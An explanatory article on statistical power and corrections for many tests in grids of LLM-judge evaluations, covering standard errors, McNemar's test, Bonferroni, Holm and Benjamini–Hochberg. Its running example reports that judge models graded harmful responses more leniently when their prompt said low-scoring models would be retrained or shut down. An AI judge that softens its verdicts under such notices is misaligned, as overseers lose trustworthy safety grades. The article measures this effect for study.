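# Statistical power and aggregate binomial tests for small effects in LLM evaluation grids

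## What is an evaluation grid, and what does a test on one cell ask?

Large language models (LLMs) are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because human graders are slow and expensive, researchers often use a second LLM, called a *judge*, to grade or compare an LLM's answers. Details that should not matter, such as the order of two answers or a remark in the prompt, can affect a judge's scores or choices, and many studies try to measure how much.

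Such studies tend to measure an effect in every combination of several judges, conditions and datasets. A study of this kind is an *evaluation grid*, and one combination, say one judge under one condition on one dataset, is a *cell*. The effects are often only a few percentage points, and a cell seldom holds more than a few hundred graded answers, which is usually too few to tell so small an effect from chance. Many researchers therefore count how many cells show an effect in the same direction and work out how often coin flips would give so lopsided a count. Deciding whether that works takes a handful of statistical ideas, nearly all of which already come up in a single cell.

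### A grid built on one added notice

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges grade more leniently when the prompt mentions the consequences of a bad grade. They assembled 1,520 responses to questions from the public benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard, which deal with harmful requests, and MT-Bench, which deals with general quality. The responses included plainly safe answers, subtly harmful ones, overtly harmful ones and refusals. Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe.

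At baseline, the judge's system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the material to be graded, was a single line about being a helpful assistant. In each of three treatment conditions, the researchers added a short notice. The first said that models with low scores would be retrained, the second that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. Everything else stayed the same. Three judges each graded 1,520 responses under all four conditions, producing 18,240 verdicts.

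An *item* is one question, response or pair of responses given to a model. Here each item is a response, and every judge sees the same items under every condition. Each cell combines one judge, one notice and one type of response from one benchmark. A cell has 150 items or slightly fewer on the two safety benchmarks. On MT-Bench it has at most 80, and about ten for one of the judges.

The *shift* in a cell is the rate of a verdict under treatment minus its rate at baseline, in percentage points. The judge Qwen2.5-72B labeled 38.7% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe at baseline and 32.7% with the retraining notice in its prompt, so the shift is −6.0 points. Here are the nine cells for those responses.

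| Judge | Unsafe at baseline | Shift, retraining | Shift, shutdown | Shift, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

All nine shifts are negative, meaning more lenient. But verdicts on subtly harmful responses have the most room to change, and they generally moved the most. Shifts elsewhere in the grid are smaller and less consistent. On the plainly safe WildGuard responses, Qwen2.5-72B had shifts of +0.7, +0.7 and +1.3. In a cell of 150 items, one response accounts for 0.67 of a point, so a shift of +0.7 means that the count of unsafe verdicts went from three to four. Averaged over all response types on the two safety benchmarks, the shift for each pairing of judge and notice was between −2.2 and −3.5 points.

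In another grid, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine prompting and voting strategies on five judges to see which brought their choices closer to those of humans. Every configuration used the same 400 MT-Bench items. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) put 15 judges through 12 tests of 150 to 500 items each. One test adds a sentence claiming that, for example, 90% of people prefer the worse of two answers.

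### Where chance comes in

A shift is a net figure, so it can hide many changes in opposite directions. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example with the same structure as a judge's verdicts. Of 161 myeloma patients, 65 had a complete response before a further round of therapy and 75 had one after it. Sixteen patients gained a complete response and 6 lost one, for a net gain of 10. The other 139 had the same result both times.

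An item whose verdict differs between the two conditions is a *discordant item*. Only discordant items provide evidence about the direction of an effect. If 16 verdicts change in one direction and 6 in the other, there may be a real effect; if the split is 12 to 10, the difference is probably mostly chance.

Verdicts can change even if the added sentence has no effect. One reason is that LLMs generate text partly at random. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice, the LLM judges released in 2026 changed between 2 and 9% of their verdicts on a set of everyday user questions. The other reason is that the items are a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. A different draw would have given a somewhat different result.

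Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, and illustrates data noise with one model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52. Even if both models always give the same answer to the same question, the number right out of 100 typically varies by about 5 from one set of questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better. Someone who cares only about those 100 questions can ignore data noise, but few people who publish a result about judges care only about the questions they tested.

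The *standard error* measures the noise in an estimate, such as a measured shift. It is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value when chance is the only source of error. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

### Coin flips and p-values

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no effect, were true. The University of York's *Introduction to Statistics for Research* gives the example of a trial of a heart drug in 12 patients. Eleven had fewer attacks of angina on the drug than on placebo, and one had more. If the drug had no effect, each patient would be equally likely to have more or fewer attacks on it, and the number who had more would have the same distribution as the number of heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin.

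That number follows the *binomial distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible count of successes in a fixed number of independent tries. With n tries that each succeed with probability p, the probability of exactly k successes is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tries succeed. The average count is np and its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(np(1 − p)). For a fair coin these come to n/2 and √n/2.

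Twelve coin tosses can produce 4,096 equally likely sequences. One of them has no heads and 12 have exactly one, so the chance of one head or fewer is 13 in 4,096, or about 0.003. A two-sided test also counts the equally lopsided outcomes of 11 or 12 heads, which doubles the probability to a *p-value* of 0.006. A one-sided test counts only outcomes in the direction the researchers predicted, so its p-value is 0.003, but it cannot detect an effect in the opposite direction, however large.

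More generally, a p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress the other assumptions. Those assumptions matter because a small p-value can mean that the effect is real, that the tosses were not independent, or that someone ran many analyses and showed the best one. You can't tell which from the p-value alone. A p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people often read it that way. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including people who teach research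 methods.

A result is called *significant* if its p-value is below the *significance level*, a cut-off chosen in advance and usually set at 0.05. When there is no effect and the assumptions hold, a test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. A test can also miss an effect that exists. Its *power* is the probability that it gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Power depends on the effect size, so the same test may detect a shift of 10 points almost every time and a shift of 2 points hardly ever.

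The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true shift that a test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Soumik puts it at 4 to 5 points for 400 items, and two of the five judges in that grid showed gains too small to reach significance. A non-significant result like this does not show that the effect is absent, because the cell may have had too few items to detect it.

A *confidence interval* is often more useful than just knowing whether a result is significant, because it gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Over many studies whose assumptions hold, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. If the interval excludes zero, the shift is significant at the 0.05 level, although the interval and the significance test can disagree slightly near the cut-off.

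### Twenty cells with a true shift of two points

We use a made-up grid as an example so that the true effect is known and every method can be applied to the same numbers. The grid has 20 cells, each comparing 300 items at baseline and under treatment. The true shift in every cell is +2 percentage points, and 12% of the items are discordant, meaning that the verdict on them differs between baseline and treatment. An average cell therefore has 36 discordant items, of which 21 change in the direction of the effect and 15 change against it. The difference of 6 items out of 300 is the 2-point shift. We first treat the cells as independent, as if each had its own 300 items, although real grids rarely meet that condition.

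The 12% is a judgment call, because the number of discordant items can't be calculated from the rates and shifts that Gupta and colleagues tabulate for each cell. But repetition alone flips up to 9% of verdicts for some current judges, and Lukassen and colleagues cite an experiment in which appending an observer's opinion to the input flipped 12.1% of the decisions of a model called Jev. The share of discordant items would be lower on easy items, where judges rarely change their verdicts, though it can never be lower than the shift itself.

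The standard error of one cell's shift follows in a few steps. Give each item a score of +1 if its verdict changes in the direction of the effect, −1 if it changes the other way, and 0 if it stays the same. The shift is the average of these scores. With probabilities of 0.07 for +1 and 0.05 for −1, the average is 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02. The square of the score is 1 for a discordant item and 0 for any other, so its average is simply the discordant share, 0.12. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

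0.12 − 0.02² = 0.1196.

The variance of an average over 300 independent items is 300 times smaller, and the standard error is its square root:

√((0.12 − 0.02²) / 300) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

So in a single cell the effect and the noise are the same size.

A significance test drops the 0.02² from the formula, since the true shift is zero under the null hypothesis. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* gives both versions of the formula, one for the test and one for the confidence interval. The difference is negligible here, with 2.00 points for the test and 1.997 for the interval. A coin-flip calculation gives the same result. As Fagerland and colleagues explain, if the treatment has no effect, the discordant items split like tosses of a fair coin. Thirty-six tosses give 18 heads on average with a standard deviation of √36/2 = 3, so the 21 in the example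 are one standard deviation above average.

Suppose the judge calls about 35% of responses unsafe, and the researchers test without pairing, using 300 different responses in each condition instead of the same 300 in both. The standard error would rise to about 3.9 points, because differences between the two sets of responses would add noise. Bringing it back down to 2.0 points would take nearly four times as many items. For this reason, Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever practicable, and most grids of judges can use them at no extra cost.

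Even with pairing, one cell provides little evidence. A cell that measures exactly the true shift has a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to +5.9 points and a p-value of about 0.32. By chance, about a third of the cells will land more than one standard error from the truth, either below zero or above 4 points. Only the high ones, roughly one cell in six, will be significant in the right direction. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their grid, where some cells had too little power to be tested individually.

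Weak results can provide stronger evidence when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the case of five independent studies of the same question, each with a p-value of 0.10. None is significant, yet a standard formula for combining them gives 0.01. Similarly, most of the 20 cells in the example will look null even though every one has an effect. Together, they provide far more evidence than any single cell.

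## How small an effect can a cell of a few hundred items detect?

In the made-up grid, a cell of 300 items has a standard error of 2 points, equal to the true shift, so a test on one cell usually misses the shift. The standard error also determines how often the test misses it and how large a shift must be for the test to usually detect it.

### The minimum detectable effect

A measured shift is significant at the 0.05 level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift lies exactly on that line, chance is as likely to put the measured shift below the line as above it, and the power is 50%. For 80% power the true shift has to lie further out. Measured shifts roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true shift must therefore be 0.84 standard errors past the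 line:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error.

For the example this gives 2.80 × 2.0 = 5.6 points, nearly three times the true shift.

If the true shift is 2 points, a cell's result is significant when the measured shift exceeds 3.92 points, which is 0.96 standard errors above the true value. A bell curve has 16.9% of its area beyond that point. A two-sided test also counts measured shifts below −3.92 points, which adds about 0.15%. The power is therefore about 17%, so about five in six cells with a true 2-point shift will fail to detect it.

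Turning the formula round gives the number of items needed:

n = 2.80² × variance per item / shift² ≈ 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.02² ≈ 2,350.

Detecting a shift of 2 points would take nearly eight times as many items as the cell contains. The required number of items is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so detecting a shift of 1 point would take four times as many items as detecting a shift of 2 points.

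A one-sided test is a little more sensitive because its critical value is 1.64 instead of 1.96. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses one to look for small accuracy losses in models optimised for efficiency, where a loss is the only outcome of interest. In the example, a one-sided test would raise the power to 26% and lower the minimum detectable effect to 5.0 points, which is still far too large for detecting a shift of 2 points.

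### Why the discordant share matters more than accuracy

Suppose the researchers used different items in the two conditions. If p₀ and p₁ are the rates of a verdict at baseline and under treatment, the standard error of their difference is

√((p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n).

With rates around 35% and 300 items in each condition, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 10.9 points. Detecting a 2-point shift would take roughly 9,000 items per condition.

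Pairing helps because most of that variance has nothing to do with the treatment. A plainly dangerous response is judged "unsafe" in both conditions, and a harmless one is judged "safe" in both. The mix of such responses in the sample shifts both rates equally, so it cancels in the difference. In the formula, pairing subtracts twice the covariance, which measures how much the two verdicts on an item vary together. This leaves the discordant share minus the square of the shift, the same variance that the scores of +1, 0 and −1 gave earlier. In the example, the correlation between the two verdicts on an item is about 0.74.

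Once the items are paired, the rates no longer appear in the formula. Suppose two cells have 300 items each. In the first, the judge labels half the responses unsafe and 5% of the items are discordant. In the second, it labels only 10% unsafe, but 15% are discordant. An unpaired analysis would give the first cell the larger standard error, 4.1 points against 2.4. A paired analysis gives it the smaller one, 1.3 points against 2.2. The rates only limit how many items can be discordant, because a judge that rarely labels responses unsafe can't give many items different labels across the two conditions.

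Pairs of real models with similar accuracy can differ widely in discordance, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other wrong. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares neighbours on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions. The models ranked seventh to tenth all score about 60%. Discordance is 4.9% between the seventh and eighth, 12.2% between the eighth and ninth, and 20.2% between the ninth and tenth. The first two pairs have nearly equal accuracy gaps, 0.91 and 0.86 points, but detecting those gaps with 80% power would take 4,628 questions for the first pair and 13,086 for the second.

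### McNemar's test

The coin-flip calculation on discordant items is the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no verdicts. It dates from 1947 and is called McNemar's test. If b verdicts change in one direction and c in the other, the distance of b from an even split, in standard deviations, is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and the result is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

This version approximates the binomial distribution with a bell curve. The exact version adds up the binomial probabilities, as in the angina trial, and doubles the total. A compromise called the mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. The three can give different results for the same data. If a cell in the example has 24 changes in the direction of the effect and 12 against it, a shift of 4 points, the bell-curve version gives p = 0.046, mid-p gives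 0.047 and the exact test gives 0.065.

The exact test is stricter than it needs to be, which lowers its power. Fagerland and colleagues calculated false-positive rates at a nominal 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate never exceeded 3.7% for the exact test and stayed below 5% for mid-p, while the bell-curve version sometimes went over 5% but never beyond 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test at all. The loss of power shrinks as cells grow. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, designed for 80% power, the exact test typically reached 76% and the other two 79%. In the running example, the exact test would cut the power from 17% to roughly 13%.

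The exact test also needs at least six discordant items to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because five changes in one direction and none in the other give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. A shift of 2 percentage points in 300 items is a net change of six on average. Even if no verdict moved against the effect, the test would detect it little more than half the time.

The test depends only on b and c, so a published shift can't be tested without them. In the grid of Gupta and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B shifted by −6.0 points under the retraining notice, a net change of nine verdicts among 150. If nine verdicts became more lenient and none stricter, the exact p-value is 0.004. With 12 more lenient and 3 stricter it is 0.035, and with 15 and 6 it is 0.078. All three splits would produce the same entry in the published table. Authors could make the test possible by reporting b and c for each cell.

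### Detectable shifts from 100 to 1,000 items

The table gives the smallest shift that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level can detect with 80% power. This shift is 2.80 × √(discordant share / items), expressed in percentage points.

| Items in the cell | 5% discordant | 12% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| 300 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
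| 500 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The formula gives 6.3 points for 100 items at 5% discordance, but a shift cannot be larger than the discordant share, so no possible shift would give that cell 80% power. The entry below it is rough because it rests on about ten discordant items.

Soumik's figure of 4 to 5 points for 400 items is consistent with these numbers if 8 to 13% of items are discordant. A cell of 150 items, the usual size on the safety benchmarks of Gupta and colleagues, could detect shifts of 7.9 points or more at 12% discordance. Only one of the nine shifts tabulated earlier, DeepSeek-R1-32B's −9.8, is larger. On MT-Bench, which has at most 80 items, the minimum would be 10.8 points or more at the same discordance.

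Judges' inconsistency limits how low the discordant share can go. Some current judges change 9% of their verdicts on repetition alone. If such a judge gives one verdict per item and condition, a cell of 300 items has a minimum detectable shift of about 4.9 points, however well the researchers chose the items. Averaging several answers per item would lower that minimum, while correcting for the number of cells tested would raise it.

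Studies that look for effects of a few points sometimes use samples of roughly the size needed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched for biases that LLMs fail to mention, used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs in its final stage and found 52 biases averaging 3.4 points. Only 35 of the 52 confidence intervals exclude zero, perhaps partly because they were calculated with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two independent samples and so loses the benefit of pairing.

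The same kind of calculation helps interpret a null result. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift when they pass between LLMs, compared 172 paired scores and found a nonsignificant difference of 0.009 on its scale. The same factor of 2.8 gave a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033. The paper concludes that the result fits a small real effect at least as well as no effect, and that telling them apart would take a sample 10 to 15 times as large.

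### Power analysis comes to language models

Psychologists and medical researchers have planned studies this way for decades, but language-model researchers adopted the practice late. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) studied GLUE, then a leading collection of language-understanding tests. They estimated each test's minimum detectable effect against the best model of the time and compared it with the improvements that papers claimed. On MRPC, with 1,725 items, a new model needed a lead of 1.62 points for 80% power, while the average claimed improvement was 0.63. On SST-2 the figures were 1.02 and 0.57. By their estimate, only 46% of the reported improvements they examined had adequate power, and they suggested that the field consider no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

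Card and colleagues calculated power by simulation. The researcher assumes a shift and a discordant share, generates thousands of artificial datasets with those properties, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of tests that are significant. This method works for any test, including those with no convenient formula. In their worked example, which is close to the running one, 500 items with a true gain of 2 points and 10% discordance gave a power of about 25%. The formula above gives 29%, and the difference comes from their use of the exact version of McNemar's test. With 2,000 items, the power was nearly 80%.

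Miller gave a general sample-size formula, which also covers scores that are not simply right or wrong:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' expected scores. σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of each model's answers to a given question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers sampled per question. When each model gives one yes-or-no answer per question, the bracket equals the discordant share minus δ², so the formula is the same as the one above. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, the answers have no randomness, and detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. The running example has nearly the same variance, 0.12, and would need about 1,050. Miller advises that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, several times the size of a typical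 cell.

Kotawala warns that standard power calculators, most of which assume unpaired data, can easily lead to a sample size that is too small for a paired comparison. If two models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and their answers have a correlation of 0.3, a paired comparison needs 1,028 questions for 80% power. One shortcut is to multiply the unpaired sample size by 1 minus the correlation. This works if the unpaired figure is 1,471 per model, which is correct for two independent samples. But some formulas give 736 because they count the variance of only one model, and the shortcut then returns 515. A study with 515 questions would have about 50% power. Kotawala lists three widely used tools as sources of the lower figure, without claiming that published studies have made the mistake. To check a calculator, a reader can enter 65% and 60% and see whether it returns about 1,470.

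Kotawala also applied the paired formula to an older public leaderboard, comparing each pair of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests. In 11 of the 40 comparisons, which Kotawala calls unresolved, the test had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were unresolved, as were four of the ten between 2 and 5 points, but no gap above 5 points was. On MMLU-Pro, even with 12,032 questions, four of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten were unresolved. The count rose to six after a correction for questions on the same subject, which provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions.

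A comparison counts as resolved when the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so a difference can be significant by the usual standard and still be unresolved. The eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro, for example, differ with p = 0.007. As Kotawala acknowledges, the label for a single pair contains no information beyond its p-value. The 11 out of 40 are better read as evidence about the size of the tests than as a list of false rankings. The formula does work well for planning on real data. When Kotawala drew samples of the prescribed size from three of the comparisons, 1,000 times each, McNemar's test detected the gap in 80 to 83% of the samples.

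### Are the error bars themselves right?

All of these calculations treat the measured rate or shift as normally distributed. This approximation rests on the central limit theorem (CLT) and improves with the number of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it is too inaccurate for small tests. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and checked how often the usual 95% interval for a model's accuracy contained the true value. With 100 questions, it did so 92.5% of the time. Smaller tests did worse, and so did the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.

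The usual interval is least reliable near 0 and 100%, where the estimated standard error shrinks towards zero. For the judge that called 3 of 150 plainly safe responses unsafe, it runs from −0.2% to 4.2%, though a rate cannot be negative. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which contains every true rate that would make the observed rate unsurprising, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate. Here it runs from 0.7% to 5.7%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior in which all rates are equally plausible and updates it on the data. After k unsafe verdicts in n items, the result is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

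Neither of these applies directly to a shift. For paired comparisons, the paper recommends a Bayesian calculation that includes the correlation between the two sets of answers. In its simulations, the non-Bayesian methods fell well short of 95% coverage when there were few questions.

How much this matters for a cell of 300 items is less clear, because the simulations stop at 100. For a shift, the number of discordant items is a better guide than the total number of items. With 36 discordant items, as in the running example, the bell-curve and mid-p versions of McNemar's test nearly agree. A cell of 150 items with 5% discordance has only seven or eight, too few to put much trust in the bell-curve approximation. More accurate intervals do not make a small cell more sensitive, because they are wider where the usual intervals are too narrow.

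### Significant cells overstate the effect

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. A cell in the example needs a measured shift of about 3.9 points to be significant, but the true shift is 2 points. Every significant cell with the correct sign therefore overstates the effect at least about twofold. The average size of a significant shift is about 5.0 points, or 2.5 times the true shift.

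Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error. A type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. In the example, fewer than 1 in 100 significant cells would have the wrong sign. Both errors get worse as power falls. The exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a concern below about 50% power, whereas sign errors become common only below about 10%. A cell of 1,000 items in the example would have 45% power and an exaggeration ratio of about 1.5.

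Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference of 8 points had a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015. But other research on sex ratios at birth suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the effect about eightfold on average.

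The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, because the study's own significant estimate is in doubt. Suppose researchers see a significant shift of 5 points in one cell of the example and plan a follow-up with 80% power to detect a shift of that size, which takes about 380 items. But the true shift is still 2 points, so the follow-up has only about 20% power. It will probably miss the shift, and they may wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke.

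*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by the psychologist Lakens and colleagues, argues that these error measures help neither to design studies nor to interpret results. It favors reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant. In a reply below Lakens's blog post *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (2025), Gelman defends the measures as a way to understand what happens when people select results for significance. For a grid, both approaches lead to the same warning. The critical effect size in the example is 3.9 points, so if the true effect is a plausible 2 points, a significant cell must overestimate it.

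## What goes wrong when the grid is read one cell at a time?

A test on one cell of 300 items usually misses a 2-point shift, but in a grid with many cells, some will be significant. Researchers naturally want to report those cells as the places where the effect occurs, but some may well be false positives if the tests aren't corrected for how many were run. Correcting them makes each test so strict that it misses almost every small effect.

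### How false positives add up

Suppose a grid has 20 cells, none of them has an effect, and the tests are independent. Each test at the 0.05 level has a 95% chance of a non-significant result, so the chance that all 20 are non-significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 64%. Statisticians call this chance the *family-wise error rate*, where a *family* is the set of tests over which they want to control errors. Four models and 18 subjects would produce 72 tests, which raises the rate to about 97%.

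When there are no effects, the average number of false positives is 5% of the number of tests, or one for 20 tests and 3.6 for 72. The actual number varies, and 20 independent tests have a 26% chance of producing two or more false positives and an 8% chance of producing three or more.

In the running example, where every cell has a true shift of 2 points and 17% power, an average of 3.4 cells are significant. A grid with a real effect everywhere typically has three or four significant cells, compared with one in a grid with no effect anywhere. It's hard to tell these grids apart by looking at which cells have stars, and the table doesn't show whether a particular star reflects a real effect.

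### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Researchers usually deal with this by making each test stricter. Suppose six cells give the p-values 0.004, 0.009, 0.027, 0.031, 0.045 and 0.40. Without a correction, five are significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the cut-off is 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and only the cell with p = 0.004 passes. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 0.05, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the six separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent.

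Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, the one after that with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.004 is below 0.0083 and 0.009 is below 0.010, but 0.027 is above 0.0125, so the method stops with two significant cells.

Relaxing the cut-off is safe because when the method reaches its first cell without a real effect, all the other cells without one are still in the remaining list. Dividing 0.05 by the length of that list is therefore at least as strict as dividing it by the number of cells that could produce a false positive.

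The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results that a study declares significant. The cut-off is 1 × 0.05/6 for the smallest p-value, 2 × 0.05/6 for the second smallest, and so on. The method starts from the largest p-value and works down to the first one that is at or below its cut-off. That result is significant, and so is every result with a smaller p-value. Here 0.40 and 0.045 are above their cut-offs, but 0.031 is below 4 × 0.05/6 ≈ 0.033, so four cells are significant. They include the cell with 0.027, even though its own cut-off is 0.025.

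| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant cells | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni and Holm suit a researcher for whom even one false positive would be a serious mistake, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits one who is listing cells for follow-up and can accept that about one in 20 may be wrong. That 5% is an average over many studies, so any one list can contain a larger share of errors. If no cell has an effect, every significant result is a false positive, so controlling the false discovery rate is the same as controlling the family-wise error rate.

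Benjamini–Hochberg also depends on how the tests are related, which the other two don't. Song and Tseng (2014), in *Hypothesis Setting and Order Statistic for Robust Genomic Meta-Analysis*, note that it works when the tests are independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that small p-values tend to occur together. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli variant allows other kinds of dependence but can be very cautious. In Song and Tseng's simulation with correlated genes and a 5% target, the false discovery rate was 4.7% with Benjamini–Hochberg and 0.4% with Benjamini–Yekutieli.

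Papers often report adjusted p-values instead of changing the cut-off. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, describe the calculation for a family of 27 tests. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 27, the next by 26 and so on, raises any adjusted value that is below the previous one to match it, and caps the results at 1. For the six cells above, Holm's multipliers of 6, 5 and 4 turn the first three p-values into 0.024, 0.045 and 0.108. The fourth would be 3 × 0.031 = 0.093, but it is raised to 0.108 because a cell can't pass after a cell with a smaller p-value has failed.

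The methods sometimes agree. Rao and Callison-Burch list eight p-values below 0.05 in that family. The three smallest survive Holm and would also survive Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg would keep the same three, because the fourth, 0.0079, is above its cut-off of 4 × 0.05/27 = 0.0074.

### What a correction costs

In the running example, Bonferroni lowers the significance level to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. The true shift is one standard error, so a cell is significant only if chance adds about two more. That happens about 2% of the time, compared with 17% for the uncorrected test. The chance that at least one cell survives is

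1 − (1 − 0.0215)²⁰ ≈ 0.35.

About two times in three, a researcher who compares 6,000 items across 20 cells, with a real effect in every cell, finds nothing significant. Any cell that survives the correction for multiple comparisons must have a measured shift of at least 6 points, three times the true shift, so the correction also makes the exaggeration worse.

Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg hardly help. Holm's first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so the chance that any cell survives is still 35%. Benjamini–Hochberg raises it to about 38%, because its cut-offs loosen when several p-values are already small, and a grid of weak cells rarely produces enough of those.

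The table shows how the Bonferroni correction reduces power for families of different sizes. Each cell still has 300 items, 12% of them discordant, and the last column gives the number of items per cell needed to detect a 2-point shift with 80% power.

| Tests in the family | Power for a 2-point shift | Minimum detectable effect | Items needed per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5.6 points | 2,350 |
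| 20 | 2.2% | 7.7 points | 4,480 |
| 72 | 0.8% | 8.5 points | 5,380 |
| 720 | 0.1% | 9.6 points | 6,970 |

Correcting for multiple tests takes fewer extra items in a well-powered study than many people expect. A family of 720 tests needs about three times as many items per cell as a single test for the same power. But if the cells are too small, correcting for even 20 tests removes most of their already low power.

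*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) shows the same trade-off with effects expressed as Cohen's d, a difference divided by a standard deviation. In the study, 37 LLMs filled in a workplace questionnaire as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, using the profiles of 100 real people. For a paired comparison of 100 respondents, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80/√100 = 0.28. But 37 models make 666 pairs, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/666, or 0.000075. This raises the critical value to 3.96 and the minimum detectable effect to (3.96 + 0.84)/√100 = 0.48.

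The 0.48 figure applies to Holm's first and strictest step. A study with many strong effects would do better because the cut-offs relax at later steps, but this doesn't help with weak effects. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the respondent's gender in the profile, answers moved by 0.12 on this scale, too little to detect reliably with or without a correction. They call this result directional and don't claim significance for each cell.

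### Vote counting

Some readers count the significant cells and, if only three out of 20 are significant, conclude that the effect is mostly absent. Researchers who review literature call this *vote counting*. In the version Becker (2007) describes in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, each study counts as a vote for an effect, against it, or for no significant result, and the category with the most votes wins.

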